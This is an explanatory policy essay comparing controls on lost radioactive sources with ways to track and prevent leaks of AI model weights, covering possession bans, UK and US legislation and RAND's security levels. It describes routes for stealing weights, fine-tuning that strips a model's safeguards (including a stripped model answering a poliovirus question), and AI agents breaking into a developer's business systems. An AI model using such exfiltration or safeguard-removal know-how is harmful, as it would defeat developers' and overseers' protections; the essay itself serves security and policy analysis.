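# Lessons from orphan radioactive source accidents for tracking leaked model weights

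## Radioactive sources, model weights and how control over each is lost

A radioactive source is a quantity of radioactive material, usually sealed in a metal capsule, made for use in medicine, industry or research. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, manufacturers use them to sterilise medical instruments, and inspection crews use them to find flaws in pipeline welds. Most sources stay under control throughout their working lives, but some go missing. Over several decades, governments have developed licences, registers, loss reports, detectors and recovery programmes to deal with missing sources.

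Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that loses control of its weights faces a problem familiar to radiation regulators, because rules about who may hold something dangerous may no longer work once members of the public have it. The comparison is not an established field of study, so anyone who draws it has to reason from separate records of radioactive source accidents and weight leaks.

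### What a sealed source is

The capsule is typically stainless steel, titanium or platinum. It may contain cobalt-60, a metal, or caesium-137, which in many sources is a talc-like powder. While the capsule is intact, the only hazard is the radiation that passes through it, which a thick enough shield mostly blocks. If the capsule breaks, the material can spread, and people can breathe it in or swallow it.

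Two numbers describe what is inside. Activity is the number of atoms decaying per second, measured in becquerels. One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays per second, and the curie, an older unit still common in American documents, equals 0.037 TBq. Half-life is the time in which the activity falls by half. If a source starts with activity A₀ and its material has half-life T, then after time t its activity is

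A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/T).

Half-lives vary widely between radioactive materials. The National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024) gives 74 days for iridium-192, 5.27 years for cobalt-60 and 30.17 years for caesium-137. After ten years, 150 TBq of cobalt-60 has therefore decayed to about 40 TBq, and the same amount of caesium-137 to about 119 TBq.

A terabecquerel (TBq) of one radioactive material can do far more harm than a terabecquerel of another, so regulators cannot judge a source's danger from its activity alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, therefore gives each material a D value, which is the activity at which an uncontrolled source could cause severe injury soon after exposure. Regulators can divide a source's activity by the D value to get a ratio that is comparable across materials. A typical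 cancer-treatment machine holds about 150 TBq of cobalt-60, whose D value is 0.03 TBq, so its ratio is about 5,000.

The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide, sorts sources into five categories, mainly by this ratio. The agency also weighed accident histories and how people use each device, and it admits that the boundaries rest on judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the dangers in much the same terms in its *Categories of radiation sources*.

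| Category | Activity ÷ D value | Typical device | Danger if unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Cancer teletherapy machine | Probably fatal after a few minutes to an hour nearby |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Radiography camera for checking welds | Possibly fatal after hours to days nearby |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Fixed gauge measuring the level in an industrial tank | Permanent injury possible after hours of handling; death unlikely |
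| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone-density scanner | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | X-ray fluorescence analyser, which identifies metals | No permanent injury |

Most sources rank low on this scale. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2003) that Americans were using about 2 million licensed sealed sources. The National Academies chapter counts about 72,000 US cobalt-60 sources in the top two categories (1 and 2), about 90 per cent of all US sources in those categories.

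The ranking covers only early injury, leaving out cancers that appear years later and the cost of cleaning up. Even a small release can be expensive to clean up. In 2019 a contractor removing a Category 1 caesium source from a research building in Washington State accidentally released about 0.037 TBq, less than a Category 3 amount. Thirteen people received low doses. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out, and the government agency in charge expected the final bill to exceed $100 million.

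### What weights are, and what it takes to run them

A large language model turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers fixed during training, and turns the result back into text. The fixed numbers are called parameters, and "the weights" usually means the file that stores them. Weights are expensive to produce. In a study of how developers could protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

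The size of the file is simple arithmetic:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. Anyone with the file can round the parameters to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each and 35 GB at half a byte, which fits on a cheap memory stick and takes about 47 minutes to transfer over a 100-megabit home connection. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes one terabyte (TB), the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive. RAND expected the size of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. That seems right for a full-size file crossing a developer's own network, but size gives less protection against theft of a rounded copy a quarter as large.

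A radioactive source irradiates anyone near it, but model weights do nothing until someone runs them. RAND lists only two other requirements for running a model, its architecture and computing power. The architecture is the plan of which numbers combine with which, and a capable engineer might work it out from the structure of the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model with rounded weights can run on a single well-equipped desktop machine, while a trillion-parameter model needs a server with several specialised chips, which a holder can buy or rent. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The holder does not need the training data or the developer's cooperation.

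The holder can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training that alters the weights, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, while someone else might train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Leaked, open-weight and hosted models

Most people who use AI never have a copy of the model's weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Because the developer hosts the model, it can log requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model.

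An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, often through a model hub (a website that stores weights, such as Hugging Face). The developer deliberately gives up the power to cut users off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China has embraced open-weight models. RAND points out that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public.

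Leaked weights are weights that left their developer's control without its permission. A leaked model works the same way on the holder's machine as an open-weight model, which the developer chose to release, and the developer can switch off neither. A rule against holding leaked weights therefore has to depend on where a file came from or which model it is, because running the file does not show whether it was leaked.

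### Rules on possession and rules on use

Radioactive sources are subject to possession-based control, meaning rules that restrict who may hold an object, whatever the holder does with it. Under the IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004), anyone who wants to "manage" a source should first get permission from a regulator. Managing includes possessing, storing and transferring a source as well as using it, so a clinic needs permission even for a source it keeps locked in a vault and never uses. The code covers Categories 1 to 3 and is not legally binding, but countries write similar duties into law. In the United States, licensees that hold Category 1 or 2 quantities must run background checks on staff, draw up a security plan and coordinate with the local police.

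A rule on use forbids particular acts, such as exposing a person to radiation without good reason or breaking into a computer with a model's help, without restricting the object itself. The authorities do not have to know who owns what, but they do have to detect the act, which often means waiting until somebody has committed it.

Possession rules can cover files as well as radioactive capsules. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years, and defines "thing" to include information in electronic form. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes AI models optimised for such images as one of the offence's targets. British law already restricted the use of such tools by forbidding making the images, and the new offence also covers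 possessing the tools. The offence did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent in April 2026, because it needed a separate starting date.

The wording of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is narrower than a licence for radioactive sources would be. It depends on what a person made or adapted the thing for, so a general-purpose image model would seem to fall outside it until somebody fine-tunes it for the forbidden purpose. The Act also protects people who received the file unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and people who had no reason to suspect what it was. It does not cover a leaked general-purpose model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its use in hacking.

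### How control is lost

A source is one object in one place, whereas a file can be copied while the original stays where it was.

The state is also the party that lacks control of an orphan source, while the developer is the one that loses control of leaked weights. The IAEA code defines an orphan source as one under no regulatory control, either because it never had any or because someone abandoned, lost or stole it, or transferred it without authorisation. In most cases, no regulator was tracking the leaked weights to begin with. The ways sources and weights escape control are still similar enough to compare.

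Of the 4,626 incidents that countries reported to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database between 1993 and 2025, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, so the true figure is presumably higher. Some thieves break in, while others try to order material under false pretences. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing U.S. Radioactive Sources* describes a man who posed as a visiting professor at the University of Rochester and ordered licensed material from suppliers. It also describes a 2003 request to Argentina for a large shipment of radioactive cobalt, in which the Texan buyer's "licence" was a registration certificate for dental X-rays. Model weights can be stolen in similar ways. An intruder can copy them over a network, an employee can carry them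 out on a drive, and an applicant can request them with false credentials.

**Loss in transit.** Nuclear News reported that more than half of the thefts in the IAEA database happened during authorised transport, and that the share has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. A source in a hospital basement is protected by walls and staff, but on the road it may have only a van and a driver. Weights are similarly exposed when a developer hands them to a cloud company, a research partner or a customer, and the known leaks fit that pattern. RAND pointed to leaks of two models that were near theDIY frontier at the time, a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and treated only one as a clear case. Meta had been sending its weights to researchers who applied for them. Mistral, a French developer, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights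 leaked through people the developer had chosen to share them with, not through a break-in at the developer. Two cases are too few to show where the main risk lies, particularly since a developer may never discover a skilful theft.

Some radioactive sources are abandoned because they outlast the businesses that own them. Disposal is expensive, few sites accept the material, and the manufacturer that promised to take a source back may have closed. In 2003, Issues in Science and Technology estimated that half a million disused sources were being kept for long periods at relatively unsecured American sites, though only a small fraction were strong enough for a serious radiological weapon. Some cancer-treatment machines were left in bankrupt clinics, and in 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic. States abandon sources too. GAO reported that as many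 as 12 Soviet-built electrical generators had been left in the Republic of Georgia, each containing between about 1,500 and 5,600 TBq of strontium-90.

An AI company that fails or loses interest in an old model can leave weights behind in much the same way, on rented servers, backup disks and the laptops of former staff. The owner of a disused radioactive source has an incentive to abandon it because disposal costs money. Deleting a file is free, so weights remain mainly because nobody remembers where all the copies are, or because somebody thinks the model may still be worth money.

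**Mistaken release.** The IAEA database also covers unintended disposal, such as when a gauge is left in a demolished factory's scrap and a steel mill melts it. By 2003 this had happened 21 times in the American steel industry, at an average cost of $12 million each, and Issues in Science and Technology adds that most of the sources responsible were too weak to be a high priority for the regulator. Weights can escape through equally ordinary mistakes, such as an engineer leaving a cloud folder open to the public or uploading the wrong file to a model hub.

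## The case for controlling possession after a leak

A developer that loses control of its weights loses its safeguards too, because anyone with a copy can remove them by fine-tuning, sometimes within minutes. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the American non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. After a leak, the law can act only on the people who have copies and the companies that serve them. One response is to ban possession of a copy.

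Supporters of possession rules want to make holding a leaked model risky, inconvenient and rare, even though no ban will reach every copy. A company with lawyers and insurers is unlikely to build a product on the weights if its directors could go to prison for it. Hobbyists would lose the public forums where they swap advice on running the model. The police could seize a copy when they find one, as they could an unlicensed radioactive source, without waiting for its owner to attack somebody.

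How much a possession ban helps depends on who gives up their copies. Suppose 10,000 people would keep a leaked model and 20 of them would use it for serious crime. If a ban leads nine-tenths of both the criminals and the harmless holders to delete it, 2 criminals are left. If it leads nine-tenths of the harmless holders but only a quarter of the criminals to delete it, 15 criminals are left, although about 1,000 holders remain in total either way. Critics of possession rules expect something like the second result. A supporter can reply that criminals rely on the harmless majority, who keep download links alive and write the software that lets an unskilled person run the model. Many criminals may also be easy to deter. That seems true of radioactive material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA regards confirmed trafficking and malicious use as rare and largely opportunistic,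 and says the people involved usually want money.

### The IAEA code of conduct

The best existing model for such rules is the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources. Governments strengthened the 2000 version after the attacks of September 2001 drew attention to "dirty bombs", conventional explosives packed with radioactive material. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the present text in September 2003.

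Under the code, every state should have a regulator that can license and inspect the holders of dangerous sources. The state should keep a national register that includes at least the sources in Categories 1 and 2. Holders should report a loss promptly, and the government should warn any other countries the danger could reach. The state should also have a plan for finding and recovering orphan sources, and should encourage scrap dealers and customs posts to look for them. Under separate guidance on imports and exports from 2004, the exporting state should check that the recipient has permission to hold a strong source before it leaves the country.

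The licence is what makes the other duties workable, because it names the person who has to report a loss. (How well registers have worked in practice is another matter.)

The code is voluntary, and a state signs up by writing to the IAEA's Director General to express political support. By August 2025, 153 of about 180 members had done so, up from 137 at an earlier IAEA count. Guidance on disused sources, which the Board approved in 2017, had commitments from only 75 countries at one IAEA count. Part of the gap exists because this guidance is newer, but disposal is also the duty that costs holders the most money.

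A letter of support does not show that a state enforces anything. At a meeting for the code's twentieth anniversary, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi spoke of "steady progress" but wanted greater political commitment (IAEA, 2023). NTI (2023), an American non-profit that scores countries on nuclear security, warned that where the law does not require adequate protection of sources, barriers to a determined terrorist "remain frighteningly low". The IAEA also says unauthorised disposal is a persistent problem in some countries, where sources turn up in scrap metal and contaminate manufactured goods.

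Even so, malicious use has stayed rare for two decades under a voluntary code with uneven enforcement, roughly as supporters of possession rules would predict. The code cannot fully explain this, because sources were scarce before anyone regulated them. Cobalt-60 comes out of nuclear reactors, so nobody can make a cancer-treatment source at home, and a thief who sells one no longer has it. Anyone who holds leaked weights can supply copies to any number of others, so a code for weights would have to create the scarcity that the IAEA could take for granted.

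The original holder's duties would carry over most easily from radioactive sources to model weights. A government could license developers and cloud companies to hold the weights of the most capable models and require them to report a leak within hours. Extending controls to a stranger who has a copy is harder, and the argument for doing so relies mainly on comparisons with other things that governments ban.

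### MacCarthy's argument for an imperfect ban

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote about published weights in August 2026, after the Trump administration had set up a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently left out open-weight ones. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. But he argues that safety reviews have no force unless the government can ban a model that fails, and a ban on weights that are already public raises the same difficulty as a leak.

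MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who makes the usual objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control have long made the same argument, and that governments that banned guns anyway made the public much safer. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people break those laws.

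He also argues that to use a banned model, people would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach those companies. The model would end up on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, alongside stolen credit cards and drug dealing, and ordinary companies and users would stay away.

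This is the best part of the argument, although "have to" is too strong. In 2023 people shared Meta's leaked model through BitTorrent, which sends pieces of a file directly between users' computers, so the authorities had no central host to shut down. A model small enough for a desktop machine does not need a cloud company either. MacCarthy's point is much stronger for a model with a trillion parameters, because few people own the server it needs and most would have to rent one from a company with a registered office and a business to protect. A ban would therefore have most effect on the largest models, which tend to be the most capable of their day, and less effect as developers fit the same abilities into smaller files. It would also depend on whether hubs and cloud companies can recognise the model among their customers' files, which is uncertain.

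MacCarthy gives no figures for guns or for images. Guns are the weaker comparison, because melting down a gun leaves one fewer in the world, while deleting a file from one laptop leaves all the other copies. Child abuse images are closer to weights. They are files that anyone can copy, British law bans possessing them, and police can search devices for them. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a database of millions of known images. Border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, but the scan finds only files already in the database. In trials with travellers who agreed to a search, 70 per cent of 44 devices yielded useful intelligence, though the officers had presumably not picked those travellers at random.

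Those powers have not made the images rare. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The count depends partly on how hard the charity looks, and nobody knows how many images there would be without a ban. Supporters can claim at most that the ban keeps the number lower than it would otherwise be.

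Reducing the number of holders is useful when harm adds up case by case, as it does with the images, because each person who gives them up reduces the harm a little. It is much less useful if one holder can cause a catastrophe. For a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, reducing the holders from 10,000 to 1,000 does little good if the person who would do it is one of the 1,000.

MacCarthy concedes that a ban has a serious gap because it would be hard to enforce against offshore facilities and against AI companies and customers outside American jurisdiction. He proposes international cooperation, particularly with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and scam centres. He hoped that AI safety talks due to begin in September 2026 would be a starting point. He also thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model had to meet American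 safety rules before its developer could sell it in the United States.

This gap matters more for leaked weights than MacCarthy's remedy accounts for, because access to the American market is an incentive for a foreign developer with a product to sell but not for a thief. One tolerant host is enough to keep a leaked model available, and Americans can download from a foreign server about as easily as from a domestic one. The IAEA's code has gained the support of 153 states in over twenty years, and it can work without the others because a cobalt source in a country without a regulator is mostly that country's problem.

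American courts have also weakened the comparison with images. On 25 August 2026, twelve days after MacCarthy's article appeared, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not prosecute Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. Anderegg had made the images by modifying Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. The court held that Supreme Court precedents on free speech already settled the matter, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling was unanimous and covers only images that do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026). One judge wrote separately that the courts could use new guidance from the Supreme Court, Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit* (2026). The court did not settle whether model weights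 count as speech. But if the Constitution protects keeping the images at home, a future defendant will surely argue that it also protects keeping the model that made them.

### Britain's ban on image generators

Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the United Kingdom has no real counterpart to the constitutional rule behind that decision. According to the Home Office's factsheet, ministers added the image-generator offence to the existing law on images because no existing offence covered the fine-tuned model itself. Offenders were fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of one particular child, then selling the results. The IWF had found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims.

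Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator. A file of weights counts as a "thing" because it is information in electronic form, so a person can commit the offence without running the model. The definition also includes programs and services, so a website that produces the images on request would count. The Act extends to things that only help to create images, which probably covers the small add-on files that many people use to adapt image models. These files hold only the changes to a general model and do nothing without it.

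The Act gives unwitting holders two defences, both of which the accused must prove. The first is that they received the file unsolicited and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, which the Act does not define. This defence applies only to a charge of possession. The second is that they did not know what the file was, which is also a defence to a charge of supplying it. Neither defence helps a person who made or adapted a generator.

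Investigators, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have their own defences. Ministers can also allow chosen organisations to hold generators for testing. A law on leaked weights would need a similar exemption, since outside researchers may have to run a leaked model to find out how dangerous it is.

Internet companies do not have to search for generators. A company that stores a user's file avoids liability if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it or blocks access after finding out. A host that never looks may never find out, so in practice somebody else has to find the generator and report it. If a company only carries traffic, its protection does not depend on removing files. If a company commits the offence, any director who consented to it is also guilty.

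The offence also applies to British nationals and British companies that act abroad. That addresses a small part of MacCarthy's offshore problem, but the offence does not cover a foreign host with foreign customers.

It is too early to say whether any of this deters people. Ministers choose when most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* take effect. A first batch began on 29 June, and a guide to the Act by the law firm DWF listed measures on sexual offending among those still to come. The Act's official text still marked section 72 as "prospective" on 25 August. No charge or later start date has come to light. Prosecutors cannot use the offence until it takes effect, and it will not apply to conduct before then.

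The possession offence is an exception, even compared with how the same Act treats closely related tools. The Act also deals with "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting and supplying these tools as crimes but does not mention possession. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), has the same scope.

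### Why a tool made for one crime is easier to define

Section 72 can be short because other statutes already define the images. A court only has to decide whether somebody made or adapted the thing to produce them. A model fine-tuned on abuse imagery usually comes with evidence of this, such as the training pictures on the same computer or the seller's advertisement. The ban also restricts the public very little, because only investigators and testers have a good reason to own such a model. The Home Office could promise that it "will not criminalise AI developers" without weakening the offence.

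A general model has no single purpose that a court could identify. The same weights can help a hospital find flaws in its network or help a criminal break into it, and the developer didn't make them specifically for either task. Radioactive sources also have good and bad uses, but regulators don't have to determine their purpose because they can define danger by measuring the material and its activity.

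Lawmakers could try to do the same for models by banning possession of weights that score above some level on a test of dangerous ability. But private holders could rarely run such a test, so they would not know whether the law covered a given file. If the law, like section 72, excused people who had no reason to suspect that what they held was banned, it would excuse many of them.

Naming the banned model avoids the testing problem, but it lets a holder who has retrained the model, or merged it with a different one, argue that the result is no longer the model on the list. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect under section 72, by bringing an image model within the section. A law that names models would have to cover derivatives as well, and courts would have to decide how much a model must change before it no longer counts as one.

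A third possibility is to treat leaked weights like stolen goods and make it an offence to knowingly keep a leaked file. This is probably the easiest version to write, since nobody has to define or measure danger. But the ban would stay in force even after another developer published a model with the same abilities. People could then lawfully use the published model for anything they might have done with the leaked one, so the ban would protect the first developer's property more than the public.

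### The Hawley bill

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill that defined what it would ban by country of origin. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a cheap and capable open-weight model. Hawley's office presented the bill in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity.

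The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. The phrase covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. The bill does not mention weights or downloads, but critics say it would make it a crime for Americans to download DeepSeek's model. Wilful violations would be punishable under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill would also ban joint research with Chinese institutions, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organisations.

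Even on the critics' reading, this rule covers acquiring weights but not possessing them. Someone who downloaded the model before the ban took effect would seem not to have violated it, and neither would someone who later copied the model from a friend in the same city, because neither person imported anything while the ban was in force. Since weights are easy to copy, an import ban without a possession ban would leave people free to copy the weights already in the country.

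The bill's breadth drew more criticism. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that its definition of AI covers all existing software. They pointed out that PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, contains code by engineers at Chinese organisations, so American companies would struggle to show that they had imported nothing Chinese. They also doubted that the government could enforce the ban and called the Justice and Commerce department teams that would monitor compliance in the main technology hubs "threadbare".

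Gupta and Reddie thought the bill unlikely to pass without heavy changes, and it has made little progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records a single sponsor, a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and no amendments. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

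## The case for putting the effort into preventing the leak

Possession bans, import bans and rules on stolen files all apply after strangers have the weights. The alternative is to put most of the effort into keeping the file under the developer's control, because nobody can reverse its release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that harmful capabilities can spread "rapidly and irreversibly" through open-weight models. The institute thinks that halting downloads can still slow the spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer one. Offering a safer model would help less after a leak, because someone who wants the weights in order to strip out the safeguards has no reason to switch.

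A single failure also costs more with weights than with sources. If a hospital loses one cobalt source, every other source stays where it was. If a developer loses one copy of its weights, it has lost control of the model, however well it guards the other copies. Every extra place that holds a copy is therefore another way to lose everything. Suppose each of n places has a probability p of losing its copy in a given year, and the places fail independently. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

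1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each site that stores the weights has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2 per cent with two sites and 33 per cent with forty. These numbers are invented to show how the risk grows with the number of sites. A developer can reduce that number this year by deleting copies, which is usually easier than making every site safer.

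The best argument for prevention is that before a leak, the government only has to influence a small number of companies with known addresses, security staff and a strong reason to cooperate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft can endanger the developer's business. After a leak, the government has to influence thousands of strangers who have paid nothing for the file. The developer's incentive is still weaker than the public would want, because a company counts its own losses from a theft but not the harm a thief does to others. This is a reason to regulate developers' security instead of trusting them to spend enough on it.

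### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five classes of attacker and, for each, the level of security that would probably stop it. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the resources that each class can put into one operation.

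| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Most that attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
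| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, $1 billion |

An insider, such as a senior researcher, belongs at SL3 despite having far less money than a syndicate, because they may already have access to the weights. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4 operations every year, but only a handful of SL5 operations.

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers and monitors the copies on its network. At SL3 even authorised staff work with the weights through software that makes copying them difficult, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5 the developer also keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving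 customers.

One SL4 measure takes advantage of the weights' large file size by using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store them. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy out. A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel, so a server could still answer many questions each second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely restrict legitimate work.

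The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The lower half of the table is therefore informed guesswork, and no public test has shown that an SL4 system stops the attackers it is meant for.

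Radiation regulators rank a source by the harm it can do, and that rank determines the holder's security duties. RAND's scale ranks attackers rather than models, and RAND leaves others to decide which level of security each model needs. So far, developers have mostly decided this for themselves.

### How far developers have got

The evaluation organisation METR examined twelve companies' safety policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as one of the components they share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

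Google DeepMind links its danger thresholds to RAND's scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as recommending roughly SL2 for a model that passes its first threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though the company accepts that a leak of such a model could be "highly damaging". SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional with $10,000, which looks low for a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

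Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can automate much of AI research, but says the whole frontier field must adopt it. This condition makes sense for the company. If one developer pays for SL4 while a rival with an equally capable model stays at SL2, a foreign intelligence service will steal from the rival, and the careful developer will have slowed its own research for little public benefit. But the condition also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Radiation regulators avoid this problem by making security a requirement of the licence, so a hospital cannot save money by neglecting security.

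Estimates of what companies have done are informal and come from outsiders. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and noted that none of this is public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not meant to withstand an attack by a state. A company could also be at SL3 in its data centre and well below it at a contractor's office.

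Work on the highest security level has started. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), whose first revision appeared in May, sets requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights, and calls defending them against such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Money alone will not solve the problem quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would take years, and notes that developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

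### Security failures in 2026

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it was good at finding software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group began using the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

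Despite its headline, the article describes people using the model, and nothing in it suggests that the weights leaked. Anthropic could still cut the group off, although the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such a breach was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The formula for n places applies to logins as well as copies, although a developer can cancel a login.

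In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found the device plugged into the back of a television. The engineer later pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights. A recorder in a meeting room picks up conversation, so know-how was more likely to be lost than weights.

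Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through software from outside suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said Cathedral never reached its weights or source code. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing.

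Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, the inner defences held against this attacker while the outer ones failed, which is roughly what a company at SL3 should expect. But Cathedral is a months-old company, and its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence of how a state would do.

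There is no public evidence that weights got out in any of these cases, but the assurances about OpenAI and Cathedral's intrusion come from the companies themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public theft of weights up to December 2025 (Meta's 2023 model leaked after the company had shared it with researchers). However, RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. A clean public record could therefore reflect either good security or skilled thieves.

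Outsiders got into the Mythos service and Anthropic's business systems through a contractor or a supplier. Thieves likewise tend to steal radioactive sources during transport. A developer would probably protect its weights better by giving fewer contractors and suppliers access than by adding more security to its own data centre.

### Ways to copy a model without its weights

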